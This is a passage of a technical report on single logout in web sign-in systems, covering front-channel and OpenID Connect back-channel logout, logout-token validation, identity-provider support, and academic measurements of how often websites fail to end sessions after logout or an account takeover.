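*Single sign-out (Front-channel logout URL) not working on client-side applications* (Biffi, 2025) describes a problem that a developer encountered in April 2025 while using Azure AD B2C, Microsoft's sign-in service for customer-facing applications. Several applications shared one sign-in, and when a user logged out of one, the identity provider correctly loaded the others' logout addresses in frames. Applications that kept their sessions on a server logged the user out, provided that their cookies were set to `SameSite=None`. An application that ran mainly in the browser failed to do so because its frame could not reach the cookies it needed to clear, and the user was still signed in after refreshing the page.

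Biffi tried Microsoft's sample logout code, listened for account events and tried to send a message from the frame to the application's open page, but none of these worked. Five weeks later he reported that the logout frame ended the session once everything was under one parent domain, with the identity provider at `login.mydomain.com` and the applications at `app1.mydomain.com` and `app2.mydomain.com`. A company can do this for applications it runs itself, but it may not control the domain of an expenses system it rents from a supplier.

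In *Front-channel logout iframe not triggering session clear in React SPA*, a developer using Okta describes a similar failure. Okta loaded the second application's logout address, and the developer could see the request in the browser, but the application kept its tokens and the user stayed signed in. As a stopgap, the application tried to renew its access token every five seconds and logged the user out if that failed, which the developer considered too much traffic for production. A reply on Okta's forum said that the application had to clear the tokens itself, through polling or back-channel logout. The thread does not establish that blocked cookies were the cause, but it shows that a logout frame can load successfully while the user stays signed in to the application.

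### Sessions outside the browser

Even if every browser allowed third-party cookies, the frames would load only in the browser where the user logs out. Connect2id's OpenID Connect server notifies the applications that the user signed in to during the identity-provider session that just ended. Ines's phone has a separate identity-provider session, so logging out on the laptop loads no frames on the phone.

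An administrator who disables Ines's account cannot use the frames to end her sessions either, because they would load in the administrator's browser, which does not have Ines's cookies. Ines can also interrupt a logout by closing the tab before all the frames have loaded.

A stolen copy of Ines's tracker cookie stops working only if the tracker responds to the frame by ending the session on its server. The tracker's overnight calendar synchronisation can continue either way because it uses tokens instead of her cookie. An AI agent using a browser on a remote machine keeps its cookies there, where the frames on her laptop cannot reach them.

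## OpenID Connect back-channel logout, from server to server

In back-channel logout, the identity provider's server sends a signed message, called a logout token, directly to the application's server. Unlike hidden frames, which load only in the browser where the user logs out, this works even if Ines has shut her laptop, her browser blocks third-party cookies, or an administrator is ending her session from another office.

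Back-channel logout requires more work from the application. The logout message carries no cookie, so the application needs another way to find the session. Jones and Bradley acknowledge in the specification that ending the session "can be more complicated than simply clearing cookies". The specification has been final since 2022, and the international standards bodies ISO and IEC adopted its corrected text in 2024.

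### Registration and the list of applications

An identity provider advertises back-channel logout in its configuration document, a public file that lists its addresses and features for applications. The field `backchannel_logout_supported` indicates whether the provider sends back-channel logout requests, and `backchannel_logout_session_supported` indicates whether those requests can identify a single session. If either field is missing, its value is taken to be false.

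The tracker registers a logout address with the identity provider, such as `https://tracker.example/backchannel-logout`. It can also set `backchannel_logout_session_required` to require a session identifier (`sid`) in every logout token.

When Ines signs in, the identity provider adds the tracker to its list of applications to notify. Some identity providers keep this list in a cookie in her browser, where they can't read it if an administrator ends the session. The tracker also has to copy the `sid` from the ID token into its own session record. WorkOS's *How to implement OIDC back-channel logout, and why almost nobody has* (2026), a guide from a company that sells sign-in software to developers, recommends storing the `sid` before building anything else, because it takes little work and the rest of the implementation depends on it.

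### What sets off a request

The specification defines the logout message but not which events should trigger it, and products differ. According to Auth0's *OIDC Back-Channel Logout Initiators*, Auth0 by default sends requests only when someone logs out, either at an application or at the identity provider. A customer who also wants a password change or an expired session to end application sessions must select those events for each application.

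Ping Identity's *Backchannel logout* describes how PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud notifies applications when a session ends for any reason. Disabling an account does not end its sessions, so an administrator who disables Ines's account must also terminate her sessions, or the tracker will receive no logout request. WorkOS tells developers that a request goes out when "IT kills the account", but Ping's product requires this extra step.

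Notifying applications of every ended session can also annoy people. If the identity provider closes sessions after 30 minutes without activity, it may log Ines out of the tracker while she is typing, because it can't detect what she does there.

### The logout token

Ines logs out on her laptop at 10:00. The identity provider creates a separate logout token for each application on its list and should send them in parallel. Each is a JSON Web Token, the same format as an ID token, with a header, a set of named values called claims, and a signature. The tracker's token could contain these claims (real identifiers are usually random strings):

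```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "aud": "tracker",
  "sub": "ines-7305",
  "sid": "laptop-a81f",
  "iat": 1796119200,
  "exp": 1796119320,
  "jti": "c2f09e",
  "events": {
    "http://schemas.openid.net/event/backchannel-logout": {}
  }
}
```

| Claim | Required? | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Yes | The identity provider that issued the token |
| `aud` | Yes | The application the token is for, so that nobody can use the tracker's token at the expenses system |
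| `sub` | At least one of `sub` and `sid` | The account |
| `sid` | At least one of `sub` and `sid` | One session of that account |
| `iat` | Yes | The time of issue, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 10:00 UTC on 1 December 2026) |
| `exp` | Yes | The expiry time, here two minutes later |
| `jti` | Yes | A unique label for this token, by which the application can recognise a repeat |
| `events` | Yes | The marker that makes this a logout token; the inner braces are normally empty |

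The specification forbids one claim in a logout token, the nonce. In a sign-in, a nonce is a random value that the application sends with its request and expects to find in the ID token that comes back. The identity provider signs logout tokens and ID tokens with the same keys, and a logout token can contain every claim that an ID token must have. An attacker who captured a logout token could therefore put it into a forged sign-in response to try to convince the tracker that Ines had just signed in. If the tracker uses nonces, it will reject the forgery because the logout token doesn't have one.

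This protects only applications that use nonces. A more direct safeguard is to label the token's type in its header as `logout+jwt`. Jones and Bradley recommend that identity providers include the label, but warn that most existing installations would break if applications required it. The label already varies between suppliers. Authlete's *OpenID Connect Back-Channel Logout 1.0*, from a company that sells components for identity providers, uses `logout+jwt`, while the sample code in Auth0's *OIDC Back-Channel Logout* accepts only the general label `JWT`. An application that used Auth0's check on Authlete's tokens would reject every logout.

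The specification advises setting a logout token's expiry "preferably at most two minutes in the future" to limit how long a captured token can be reused, but its own example token lasts an hour. Auth0's sample lasts two minutes. In Ping's sample, the issue and expiry times are about 628 days apart, presumably a mistake in the documentation.

### Delivery and validation

The identity provider sends the token to the tracker's logout address in an HTTP POST, the kind of request a browser uses to submit a form. The only required field is `logout_token`. Anyone who can reach the address can send it a POST, so the tracker has to validate the token before it ends any session:

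1. Decrypt the token, if the identity provider encrypted it.
2. Check the signature against the identity provider's keys, and reject any token that gives its signing algorithm as `none`.
3. Check the issuer, audience, time of issue and expiry, as for an ID token.
4. Check that the token contains a `sub`, a `sid` or both.
5. Check that `events` contains the back-channel logout marker. An ordinary ID token fails here.
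6. Check that there is no nonce.

The tracker may also check whether it has recently received a token with the same `jti`, and whether the issuer, `sub` and `sid` match a current or recent session. WorkOS recommends the `jti` check because identity providers sometimes resend a request. Its sample code returns success for a repeated token and does nothing further.

### One session or all of them

Ines is signed in to the tracker on two devices:

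| Tracker session | `sub` | `sid` |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop | `ines-7305` | `laptop-a81f` |
| Phone | `ines-7305` | `phone-d06c` |

The `sid` in the token above is `laptop-a81f`, so the tracker ends the laptop session and keeps the phone session active. If the identity provider had left out the `sid`, the tracker would have had to end every session belonging to `ines-7305`.

A `sid` suits an ordinary logout, and a `sub` alone suits a stolen password or a dismissal. But some identity providers can't track individual sessions and send only the `sub`, so logging out on a library computer also ends the session on the user's phone. WorkOS points out that an application has the same problem if it never stored the `sid`, because it must use the `sub` instead. If the token contains only a `sid`, that application can't find any session to end.

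"All sessions" here means all of Ines's sessions at the tracker. As with SAML, an application she opened only from her phone may not get a logout request.

A `sid` is unique only within one identity provider, so an application that accepts several providers must match the issuer as well. One `sid` can also match several application sessions. In Ping's product, if Ines signs in to the tracker twice during one identity-provider session, both ID tokens have the same `sid`. Ping gives her a different `sid` at the expenses system, whereas Auth0 gives every application the same one, and the specification allows either.

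### What the application has to build

In the simpler design, the application stores its sessions in a table on the server, and the cookie contains only a random key to one row.

```
on sign-in (id_token):
    key = new random value
    add row (key, id_token.iss, id_token.sub, id_token.sid)
    set cookie to key

on logout request (logout_token):
    t = validate(logout_token)        # if invalid, reply 400
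    if t has a sid:
        delete rows where iss = t.iss and sid = t.sid
    else:
        delete rows where iss = t.iss and sub = t.sub
    reply 200
```

The next time Ines's browser sends the cookie, the tracker finds no row and redirects her to the login page. A stolen copy of the cookie stops working at the same moment. A page already open stays on her screen until she clicks something.

All of the application's servers must share the table. Auth0's sample code keeps sessions in one server's memory, for demonstration only. If the tracker ran on two servers and each kept sessions in its own memory, the logout request would reach only one of them, and the other would still admit Ines. Auth0's *Configure OIDC Back-Channel Logout* recommends durable storage for real applications.

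Other applications keep no session records at all. They put the whole session into a signed cookie, so that any server can check it without a database. As in SAML logout over SOAP, the server then has nothing to delete, so the application needs a list of ended sessions, which it checks on every request:

```
on sign-in (id_token):
    set signed cookie to (iss, sub, sid, signed_in_at, expires_at)

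on logout request (logout_token):
    t = validate(logout_token)        # if invalid, reply 400
    keep_until = now + longest cookie lifetime
    if t has a sid:
        add (t.iss, t.sid, keep_until) to ended_sessions
    else:
        add (t.iss, t.sub, t.iat, keep_until) to ended_accounts
    reply 200

on every request (cookie):
    refuse if the signature is wrong or the cookie has expired
    refuse if (iss, sid) is in ended_sessions
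    refuse if (iss, sub) is in ended_accounts
              and signed_in_at is not later than the stored iat
```

The last rule compares times because Ines would otherwise be unable to sign in again until the entry expired. The tracker's cookies last 12 hours, so at 22:00 it can discard an entry made at 10:00, because every cookie the entry blocks will have expired. Auth0 describes a similar design, which it calls a logout token store. The list is usually much smaller than a full session table, but the application must not lose it. If a restart erased the list, the ended sessions would become valid again.

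The list of ended `sid` values also helps with timing. Suppose Ines logs out while the tracker is still processing a sign-in from the same identity-provider session. An application with a session table finds no row to delete, then adds the row a moment later. An application that also keeps the list can check it before opening the session. SAML gives its logout requests an expiry time to deal with late arrivals like this sign-in, but OpenID Connect has no equivalent rule.

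Some software already does part of this work. Auth0's *Back-Channel Logout*, which documents a toolkit for a popular web framework, describes code that validates the token and then calls a deletion function in the application's session store. Liferay, a platform for building company websites, has a built-in logout address. But WorkOS reports, without giving figures, that hardly any applications support back-channel logout. It says the endpoint takes an afternoon to build and the session store is the main work.

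### What a 200 reply is worth

The tracker must reply with HTTP status 200 if the logout succeeded and 400 if the token was invalid or the logout failed. Identity providers should also accept 204, which some web frameworks send when a reply has no content. A 400 reply can include an error code and a description for debugging, but identity providers are not expected to act differently on different codes.

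As in front-channel logout, a request for a user who is already logged out counts as a success. This rule settles the question on which the SAML committee could not agree, but it makes a 200 response weaker evidence that the user is signed out. If a fault kept the tracker from storing Ines's `sid`, it would find no matching session and reply 200 while she was still signed in. Auth0 tells applications to reject tokens with an unrecognised or expired `sid`. Doing so would expose the fault, but it would also produce errors whenever a session had ended earlier.

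Administrators can look for failures in the identity provider's logs. Ping's product records the status code of each reply, or notes that no reply came. Airlock's *Support for OIDC back-channel logout*, a page for another identity product, also describes a log of failed calls. Ines is unlikely to see any of this, because the specification defines no message for reporting to her, or to the application where she clicked "log out", which other applications failed to respond.

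### Applications that the request does not reach

The specification warns that an application "cannot be behind a firewall or NAT when used with public OPs". (An OP is an identity provider, and NAT lets many devices share one internet address.) If the expenses system runs on the company's internal network and the identity provider is a cloud service, the logout request can't reach it. Front-channel logout doesn't have this problem because Ines's browser is inside the network. The company could open the firewall to the identity provider alone, and Auth0 publishes a list of the addresses its requests come from. But the application can't fetch logouts instead of accepting incoming requests, because, as WorkOS notes, back-channel logout has no polling mode.

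An application may also be down when the request arrives. The identity provider may resend the request only if it suspects a recoverable error, such as a network outage, and "SHOULD delay retransmission for an appropriate amount of time". The specification sets neither a number of attempts nor a deadline. If the token lasts two minutes and the identity provider waits ten, it has to issue a new token for the second attempt. If it stops retrying before the tracker is running again, Ines's session lasts until it expires. Auth0 queues its requests and warns that heavy load can delay them slightly, even without a fault.

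Back-channel logout also may not reach native applications, which people install on a phone or computer. Suppliers should make clear "whether they are capable of logging out native applications or only Web RPs". An app on Ines's phone has no public address where an identity provider could send a POST request. If the app depends on a server, that server can receive the request and refuse the app's next call, but an app that works offline may keep showing stored data.

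A logout may also have to pass through an application that is itself an identity provider. Suppose a supplier runs a sign-in hub for three applications, and the hub accepts sign-ins from Ines's employer. When the employer's identity provider sends the hub a logout request, the hub has to send one to each application to end the sessions there too. The specification calls this "desirable" but does not require it. PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud could not do this as the hub, because it can send logout requests but does not support receiving them. A logout may also fail to reach the identity provider above the hub. IBM's *Single logout for OIDC applications* explains that IBM's service does not log users out of the outside identity provider they signed in through, and that its OpenID Connect logout does not extend to SAML applications.

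### Why offline access survives the logout

Under Jones and Bradley's rule, a logout should revoke refresh tokens issued without offline access and normally leave the others valid. The specification words both parts with SHOULD, which in standards language marks a recommendation that a developer may depart from for a good reason, so an identity provider can do something else and still comply.

The rule follows from the purpose of offline access. Google's *OpenID Connect* describes refresh tokens as giving access "while the user is not present in your application". If logging out revoked that access, Ines's calendar synchronisation would stop when she logged out every evening, and she would have to approve it again every morning. A refresh token without offline access only saves her from repeated redirects while she is working, and after a logout it would mainly be useful to someone who had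 stolen it.

An ordinary logout therefore changes almost nothing for software that works unattended. Even if back-channel logout works perfectly, the tracker can still read Ines's calendar that night. Identifying the sessions to end by `sub` instead of `sid` makes no difference, because offline access is supposed to outlast those sessions. To stop the synchronisation, someone has to withdraw the tracker's permission or revoke the refresh token separately.

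Some identity providers issue refresh tokens only with offline access. Google issues one only to applications that request offline access through a Google-specific setting. Microsoft's Azure AD B2C also issues one only to applications that request offline access, and its documentation shows a sample refresh token with 14 days left. Under such a policy, the rule leaves every refresh token working after a logout.

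The word "normally" allows exceptions, such as a stolen laptop, but the specification does not list any. It also doesn't define a claim for the logout reason, so the tracker can't determine whether Ines logged out or a security team ended her session. Ping adds its own claim, `cause`, with separate values for a user's logout, two kinds of timeout, and termination by an administrator. An application could also delete its refresh tokens when it receives the last of these values.

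The rule also does not specify who should revoke refresh tokens. It appears among the steps for the application, and WorkOS treats revocation as the application's job. The application can delete its copy of a refresh token or ask the identity provider to revoke it, but only the identity provider can invalidate other copies.

Some unattended software never receives a logout request. A nightly backup program, for example, may sign in with its own credentials, without a user session. Airlock's product does not send back-channel logouts for such access, or for tokens obtained by exchanging another token.

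### Which identity providers send the requests

WorkOS assures developers that their customers' identity providers "already speak" back-channel logout. The documentation of the largest ones does not bear this out.

| Identity provider | Sends back-channel logout requests? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Auth0 | Yes, on its Enterprise plan | Its own documentation |
| Ping (PingOne Advanced Identity Cloud) | Yes, by default, to applications that register an address | Its own documentation |
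| Keycloak | Very probably | Guides by others |
| Microsoft Entra ID | Apparently not | Its documentation of June 2026 mentions only front-channel logout |
| Google | Apparently not | Its reference lists neither the configuration fields nor a `sid` |
| Okta | Apparently not | Posts on its developer forum |

Microsoft (2026) states in its OpenID Connect reference that Entra ID's logout address ends the user's session and "triggers front-channel logout". Microsoft's (2026) list of ways to extend the service includes continuous access evaluation, which cuts off tokens after events such as a sign-out or password change, but it does not include back-channel logout. An administrator, Aaron B (2025), asked about back-channel logout in *Entra Back-Channel logout support*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, hoping to force disabled users out of internal applications.

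Google's reference has no `backchannel_logout_supported` field, and under the specification a missing field means the provider does not support back-channel logout. Google's ID tokens also have no `sid` claim, so an application could not match a logout to a single session.

The evidence on Okta is weaker. In *Okta back channel initiated logout*, a developer asks how an application can learn that a user has logged out of Okta, and the person replying doubts that Okta has a built-in way to call every application's logout address. In another thread, *Does OKTA supports backchannel binding for SLO?*, a developer found that single logout required two features with "front-channel" in their names and asked for an alternative, but got no answer. Okta has since built Universal Logout, its own way to end application sessions. It also owns Auth0, which sends back-channel logout requests, though Okta's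 own identity provider apparently does not.

Keycloak is open-source software that organisations run themselves. *The Hard Problem of Single Logout (SLO)* (Kim, 2026) covers its logout configuration in a guide to front-channel and back-channel logout. Liferay's instructions also list Keycloak, Entra ID and Okta in one sentence as possible identity providers, so they are not strong evidence for any of the three.

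Support is more common among smaller suppliers. Peshek's *authentik now supports Single Logout (SLO)* (2025) announced it in October 2025 for authentik, another open-source identity provider. WSO2's *Implement back-channel logout* documents it for WSO2's identity software. SecureAuth's Identity Platform does not support the specification and has no complete workaround, according to the company's *Troubleshooting* page. A company that uses Entra ID or Google for sign-in could therefore build a working logout address for its tracker and never receive a request there.

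## Two tests of what live websites do

Researchers at the University of Illinois at Chicago have twice tested whether people can end sessions on consumer websites and phone apps that they signed in to through Facebook. In 2018 they tried six remedies by hand on 95 services, each with an intruder already signed in. In 2022 they used software to sign in to websites, withdraw each site's permission at Facebook and check whether the site's cookie still worked. Neither test set up single logout, so the results describe applications that had to detect a change at the identity provider on their own.

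### An intruder who is already signed in

Suppose an intruder gets into Ines's Facebook account and uses it to sign in to a travel site as her. The travel site sets its own cookie in the intruder's browser. Ines finds out and wants to lock the intruder out of both accounts.

Ghasemisharif and colleagues recreated this situation on 29 websites, all among the 500 most visited, and on 66 popular iPhone apps. The services included dating, shopping, travel and news. A service with both a website and an app, such as Pinterest, counts twice. For each service, the researchers followed these steps:

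1. They created an account through Facebook and used it as a customer would.
2. They copied the victim's Facebook cookie into a clean browser. For phone apps, they used a proxy to insert it.
3. They signed in to the service as the intruder, and the service set a cookie of its own.
4. They carried out one remedy as the victim and checked whether the intruder still had access.
5. They set up the attack again and tried the next remedy.

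A copied cookie was usually enough for step 3. Only two of the 95 services consistently asked for the Facebook password.

Ines would probably not have noticed the intruder. None of the services alerted users to other devices or sessions, and only ten had a page that listed them. Facebook sent no alert about the copied cookie, and the intruder's session appeared in Facebook's list of sessions only if it lasted more than an hour.

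### Which remedies worked

Users could end sessions at only the ten services that listed them, and not at the other 85 (89.5%). At those ten, the user could generally lock the intruder out by changing the Facebook password and then ending every session at both Facebook and the service. At 71 services (74.7%), the researchers found nothing the user could do to lock the intruder out.

They give individual results for 15 services: one of the ten, and 14 others where they judged that some remedy affected the intruder.

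| Remedy | Services where the intruder lost access | Which ones |
|---|---|---|
| Log out of Facebook | 4 | GetDown, Hookup, Wish, Geek |
| Log out of the service | 0 | |
| Change the Facebook password | 9 | Tinder, Skout, GetDown, MeetMe, Hookup, Down, Expedia, Wish, Geek |
| Set or change the service's own password | 3 | Zoosk, Yelp, Expedia |
| Withdraw the service's permission at Facebook | 7 | Tinder, Zoosk, Skout, MeetMe, Down, Expedia, HomeAway |

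The sixth remedy, ending active sessions at the service, applied to only one of the 15, Goodreads. Combined with withdrawing permission, it ended the intruder's session on the website but not in the phone app.

The first row conflicts with the researchers' own statement that logging out of the identity provider does not affect an intruder who is already connected. Their results table marks four phone apps where it did, and they do not explain the difference. Hookup normally required a new Facebook sign-in before each session, so the intruder there may have lost access on reopening the app rather than at logout. There is no similar clue for the other three. Even if all four marks are correct, logging out of Facebook left the intruder signed in to at least 82 of the 95 services.

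Logging out of the service never ended the intruder's session, because the victim and the intruder had separate sessions there. When Ines logs out of the travel site, she ends only her own session.

After a password change, Facebook let the user choose what to do about other sessions, and its default left the intruder signed in. The result for changing the Facebook password assumes that the user instead chooses to log out everywhere, as the researchers did. Seven of the nine services then ended the intruder's session, while the other two required a new Facebook sign-in for every session anyway.

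The figure of 74.7% may be slightly low. The table shows no successful remedy for Cartwheel, one of the 15 services, and counting it would raise the number of services without a remedy to 72. At Kayak, the intruder could still read part of the account whatever the user did.

### The Single Sign-Off proposal

Even where a remedy works, Ines would have to apply it at each service separately. She would also have to consider services she has never used, because an intruder can open accounts in her name and wait for her to join. The same researchers surveyed the million most popular websites and found single sign-on at 57,555 of the 912,206 they could process.

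They therefore proposed Single Sign-Off, an extension to OpenID Connect that would shut an intruder out of everything at once. It would work as follows:

1. Ines starts the process at the identity provider, changes her password and confirms her identity with a second factor if she has one.
2. The identity provider ends all of its own sessions for her, on every device.
3. It withdraws the permission of every application connected to her account and revokes their refresh tokens.
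4. It sends a signed revocation token to an address that each application registered in advance.
5. Each application checks the token, ends all of Ines's sessions and invalidates all access tokens.
6. The application keeps her account closed until she signs in again through the identity provider. If it also accepts passwords, it makes her set a new one.
7. An application that acts as an identity provider for others sends them revocation tokens too.

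Step 6 deals with intruders who have created a second way into an account. At 22 of the 29 websites, the researchers could gain long-term control of the account, typically by changing its email address and then setting a password. Ending every session would not have removed that password.

Single Sign-Off would not always keep an intruder out, because at five websites the intruder could link a different Facebook account to the victim's account and keep signing in with it. The researchers recommend that no application let two accounts from the same identity provider open the same account.

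The revocation token closely resembles the logout token in back-channel logout, which was still a draft in 2018. The two tokens differ mainly in what an application must do when it receives one.

| | Single Sign-Off | Back-channel logout |
|---|---|---|
| Application sessions | Ends all of them | Ends one or all, depending on whether the token has a `sid` |
| Refresh tokens with offline access | Revokes them | Normally leaves them valid |
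| The application's own password | User must set a new one | Unchanged |
| Intended use | After someone has taken over an account | Any logout |

Ghasemisharif and colleagues deliberately left out options. They cited evidence that developers often misunderstand security mechanisms, and argued that every optional feature gives applications another way to differ. A user who has to choose which sessions to end may also choose wrongly and leave the intruder's session open. The researchers were particularly worried about offline access, because an intruder could keep using a refresh token that remained valid after the logout. The back-channel draft's editors were considering an extra parameter to revoke such tokens, but the researchers thought this would only add complexity.

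This is a good argument for an emergency button, but the button would make a poor everyday logout. Each use would sign Ines out on all her devices, cut off her background software and make her set new passwords at several applications, so she would soon stop logging out. Identity providers would therefore still need an ordinary logout, and applications would have to support two kinds of message, making the system less simple.

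An identity provider can also get much of the same effect with back-channel logout by leaving out the `sid`, so that applications end all of Ines's sessions, and by revoking her refresh tokens itself. It cannot make applications replace their own passwords that way. The researchers call both approaches "substantially correct" and prefer theirs mainly because it has fewer choices.

The proposal's requirements for the revocation token also conflict. The token's expiry time must be 0, the start of 1970, which prevents anyone from passing it off as a valid ID token. But the proposal also tells applications to validate it by the rules for ID tokens, which reject expired tokens. Developers would need to make an exception to the expiry check.

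The other, more serious problem is a rule that the identity provider should notify applications that received an ID token "unless the token has already expired". ID tokens usually expire long before the sessions they open, so if the intruder had signed in to the travel site the day before, the identity provider would not notify it under a literal reading of the rule. The exception is probably a mistake, because elsewhere the researchers have the identity provider notify every application associated with the account. They left implementation, which might have exposed both problems, for later work.

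They also considered whether an intruder could start the process to lock the victim out. The intruder would lose access too, and the victim would find out and could recover the account at the identity provider. That should deter a thief who wants to stay hidden, but it is less likely to deter someone who wants to harass the victim and may not mind losing access.

### Withdrawing permission from hundreds of websites

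Manual tests are slow, and the 2018 one covered few websites. *Towards Automated Auditing for Account and Session Management Flaws in Single Sign-On* (Ghasemisharif, Kanich and Polakis, 2022) describes SAAT, a program that can run such tests on many more websites. SAAT finds a site's login page, signs in with a Facebook test account and saves the site's cookies. It then removes the site from the account's connected applications at Facebook. On each of the next ten days, it returns to the site with the saved cookies to check whether they still work.

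To decide whether a cookie works, SAAT loads the login page with the cookie and again without it. It compares the two replies, looking for details such as the test user's name. On many sites, the replies showed no usable difference. SAAT processed 1,107 websites successfully and could detect a signed-in state on 470 of them.

The researchers also ran a comparison in which SAAT signed in to the sites but left their permission in place. If a cookie stopped working in both runs, they attributed the failure to ordinary expiry.

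| What happened after SAAT withdrew permission | Websites | Share of 470 |
|---|---|---|
| The site ended the session because of the withdrawal | 8 | 1.7% |
| The session ended, but through ordinary cookie expiry | 60 | 12.8% |
| The site still accepted the cookie ten days later | 318 | 67.7% |
| No result given | 84 | 17.9% |

Without the comparison, 68 sites would have appeared to respond, when only eight did. The researchers also checked SAAT's screenshots by hand. This mattered because SAAT wrongly detected a signed-in state about 3% of the time, which across 470 sites would be about 14 errors, more than the number of sites that responded.

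Sites that "accepted the cookie" could give visitors different levels of access, because SAAT recorded whether the cookie changed the page, not what a visitor could then do. A shop that greets Ines by name but asks for a password before showing her orders would count the same as one that lets a visitor buy things on her account.

### Why so few sites responded

Facebook supplies a software kit that lets a website check whether the user is still logged in to Facebook and connected to the site. In 2018, after attackers stole login tokens for 50 million users, Facebook told developers that its official kits would protect them and that sites should regularly check whether tokens were still valid.

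The kit made no visible difference in the 2022 test. Of the 470 sites, 196 initialised it. Ghasemisharif and colleagues report that none of those 196 correctly logged the user out, but also that two of the eight sites that did respond had initialised the kit. These statements contradict each other, so the true number is either zero or two out of 196, about 1% at most.

Initialising the kit only makes its functions available. The site still has to check the user's login status with Facebook and end its own session if that status has changed. In a related measurement, the researchers found that only 4.3% of the sites that included the kit called the function that checks login status.

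Facebook can also notify a site when a user removes it, if the site has registered an address for this. SAAT could not detect which sites had done so, and it is unclear whether the eight used this method or checked with Facebook themselves.

People can reasonably disagree about whether a site should end the session when a user withdraws permission. The researchers treat logout as the correct response, and it clearly is for someone with an intruder in her account. But another user might withdraw permission to stop a shop from getting data from Facebook, while expecting to stay signed in to the shop with its own password. A site that keeps the session open may be designed for that second user, or its developers may never have thought about the question.

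Withdrawing permission is also a different action from logging out of Facebook, and SAAT never triggered a logout request, so 1.7% is not an estimate of how many sites would act on one. Both experiments also provide little information about workplace applications. Unlike a person who signs in to a recipe site with Facebook, a company can require in a supplier's contract that the application end sessions on request, and can test this before paying.

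Websites seem to have done badly in both tests. The services in 2018 responded more often overall than the sites in 2022, but the seven of 95 that shut the intruder out after a withdrawal were all phone apps, and SAAT tested only websites. Among the 29 websites in 2018, Goodreads was the only one where withdrawing permission helped, and the user also had to end the active sessions.

### The check with Google and Apple

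Facebook might have been an unusual identity provider, so the researchers repeated part of the test by hand with two others. They randomly picked 50 sites that also accepted Google sign-in and 50 that also accepted Apple, 91 different sites in all. They signed in, withdrew permission at Google or Apple, and compared the results with those for Facebook. Every site behaved as it had with Facebook, except for a difference in how one site merged accounts.

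This makes it unlikely that most sites ignored Facebook but responded to Google or Apple. The check is much weaker for sites that do respond. If only 1.7% of sites end the session, a random sample of 50 will contain about one, which is too few to show whether such sites treat all identity providers alike.

### Cookies that last for months

If a site ignores what happens at the identity provider, an intruder's access lasts as long as the site's own session. Ghasemisharif and colleagues measured this in the comparison run, on 424 sites where the cookie made a detectable difference. After 40 days, 48% of them still accepted the cookie, and after 70 days, 42% (179 sites) did.

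The researchers chose 60 days as the longest acceptable session because Facebook's long-lived access tokens last that long. A film-review site may have good reason to keep people signed in for longer, and a site that handles payments should probably sign them out much sooner.

A cookie's stated expiry date was a poor guide to how long it would work. The researchers compared the typical expiry date of each site's cookies with the day the site stopped accepting them, and found 127 sites that stopped before the expiry date. This is good for security because it means the server had its own limit.

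Six sites made the opposite mistake and relied on the browser to delete expired cookies. When SAAT changed the expiry date on its copies to a year ahead, the servers kept accepting them. MasterClass accepted them for up to a month, and two other sites for the full 70 days of the experiment. A thief who edited a stolen cookie this way could stay signed in after the user's own browser had logged her out.

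### Logout buttons that do not end the session

The 2022 study also tested the most basic case, in which the user clicks the site's own logout button. SAAT saved a copy of the cookie, logged out and then tried the copy in a fresh browser. It completed a logout at only 138 of the 382 sites it processed, because logout buttons are hard for software to find. At 40.5% of those 138 sites, or about 56, the copied cookie still gave access to the account.

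The site appeared to log the user out but never cancelled the session on its server. It probably only deleted the cookie from the browser. This failure is more basic than most of those in the Finnish university study, where a surviving second session let the user back in.

A larger study found a lower rate. Calzavara, Jonker and colleagues, in *Measuring Web Session Security at Scale* (2021), used passwords that people had shared on BugMeNot, a public website for avoiding compulsory registration. Their software logged out of 3,302 sites and tried the old cookies at three points:

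| When the old cookie stopped working | Sites | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 2,601 | 79% |
| Within five minutes | 97 | 3% |
| Between five minutes and ten days | 135 | 4% |
| Still working after ten days | 469 | 14% |

The five-minute check allows for sites that need time to pass a logout on to several databases. It changed the result very little, so this delay explains few of the failures.

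If SAAT tried its copies straight after logging out, its 40.5% is most comparable to the 21% of sites in the larger study that did not cancel the session at once. Differences between the samples may explain much of the gap. SAAT's 138 sites all accepted Facebook logins, while BugMeNot has many forums and games sites and excludes sites that charge for content. Calzavara and colleagues tested over 20 times as many sites, so their estimate is probably better for websites in general, but they did not measure single sign-on.

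Popular sites were no more reliable. Of the sites in the top 10,000 that the software could log out of, 19% still accepted the cookie after ten days, including Flattr, a service for making small payments to writers and artists.

These failures also limit what single logout could achieve. An application normally has one piece of code for ending a session, and a developer who adds a logout address for the identity provider is likely to reuse that code. If the code only deletes a cookie from the browser, a back-channel logout request would have no effect, because it doesn't pass through the browser.

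### Measurements since 2022

A search for studies from 2023 to 2026 found no repeat of either experiment. The figures for Facebook sign-in are therefore at least four years old, and websites may have improved or got worse since. Sites change quickly; in the 2022 study, 119 dropped Facebook sign-in within 50 days.

In an earlier Korean study, *Measurement of Remediation for Compromised User Account of Web Single Sign-On (SSO)*, Nam and Choi (2021) set out security requirements for identity providers whose users lose control of an account. In their experiments, if the identity provider did not meet the requirements, users could not cancel the attacker's session even when they knew about the attack.

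The closest recent measurement concerns password changes. For *An Analysis of the Security, Usability, and Automation Capabilities of Password Update* (2025), Krause, Suray and colleagues created accounts on 111 popular websites between September 2024 and February 2025. Two researchers separately changed the password on each site and recorded what happened. Eight sites told the user that the change would log out all devices, out of 96 where the researchers could assess this.

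The researchers counted messages and did not keep a second device signed in to see whether it lost access. Their count therefore leaves out sites that end other sessions without mentioning it, and includes sites that say they will end them but fail to. The study also used the sites' own passwords, not single sign-on. Still, if Ines changes her password because she suspects an intruder, most of these sites won't tell her whether the intruder has been signed out.

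She could look for a list of devices or recent sign-ins. Bhattacharya, Daffalla and colleagues, in *Inconsistent, Incomplete, and Insecure* (2026), searched 100 popular services, 94 for consumers and six for businesses, for such lists and for alerts. They found neither at 29 services. Ten more had lists or alerts that gave no details of the access, or only its time, which may not be enough to tell one device from another.

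For the other 61 services, the researchers signed in from a second device, posing as an intruder. They gave the device a false location, changed the browser identification it sent, and set its clock back three hours. At 41 of them, this disguised where the access came from. Ines could therefore check the list, see only what looked like her own laptop, and wrongly conclude that nobody else was signed in.

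## Okta Universal Logout and the proposed Global Token Revocation request

Okta sells a feature, Universal Logout, that can end a user's sessions at Okta and at some of her applications when Okta's software detects a threat or an administrator requests it. This means a company doesn't have to rely on the user to notice an intruder and sign out of each application herself.

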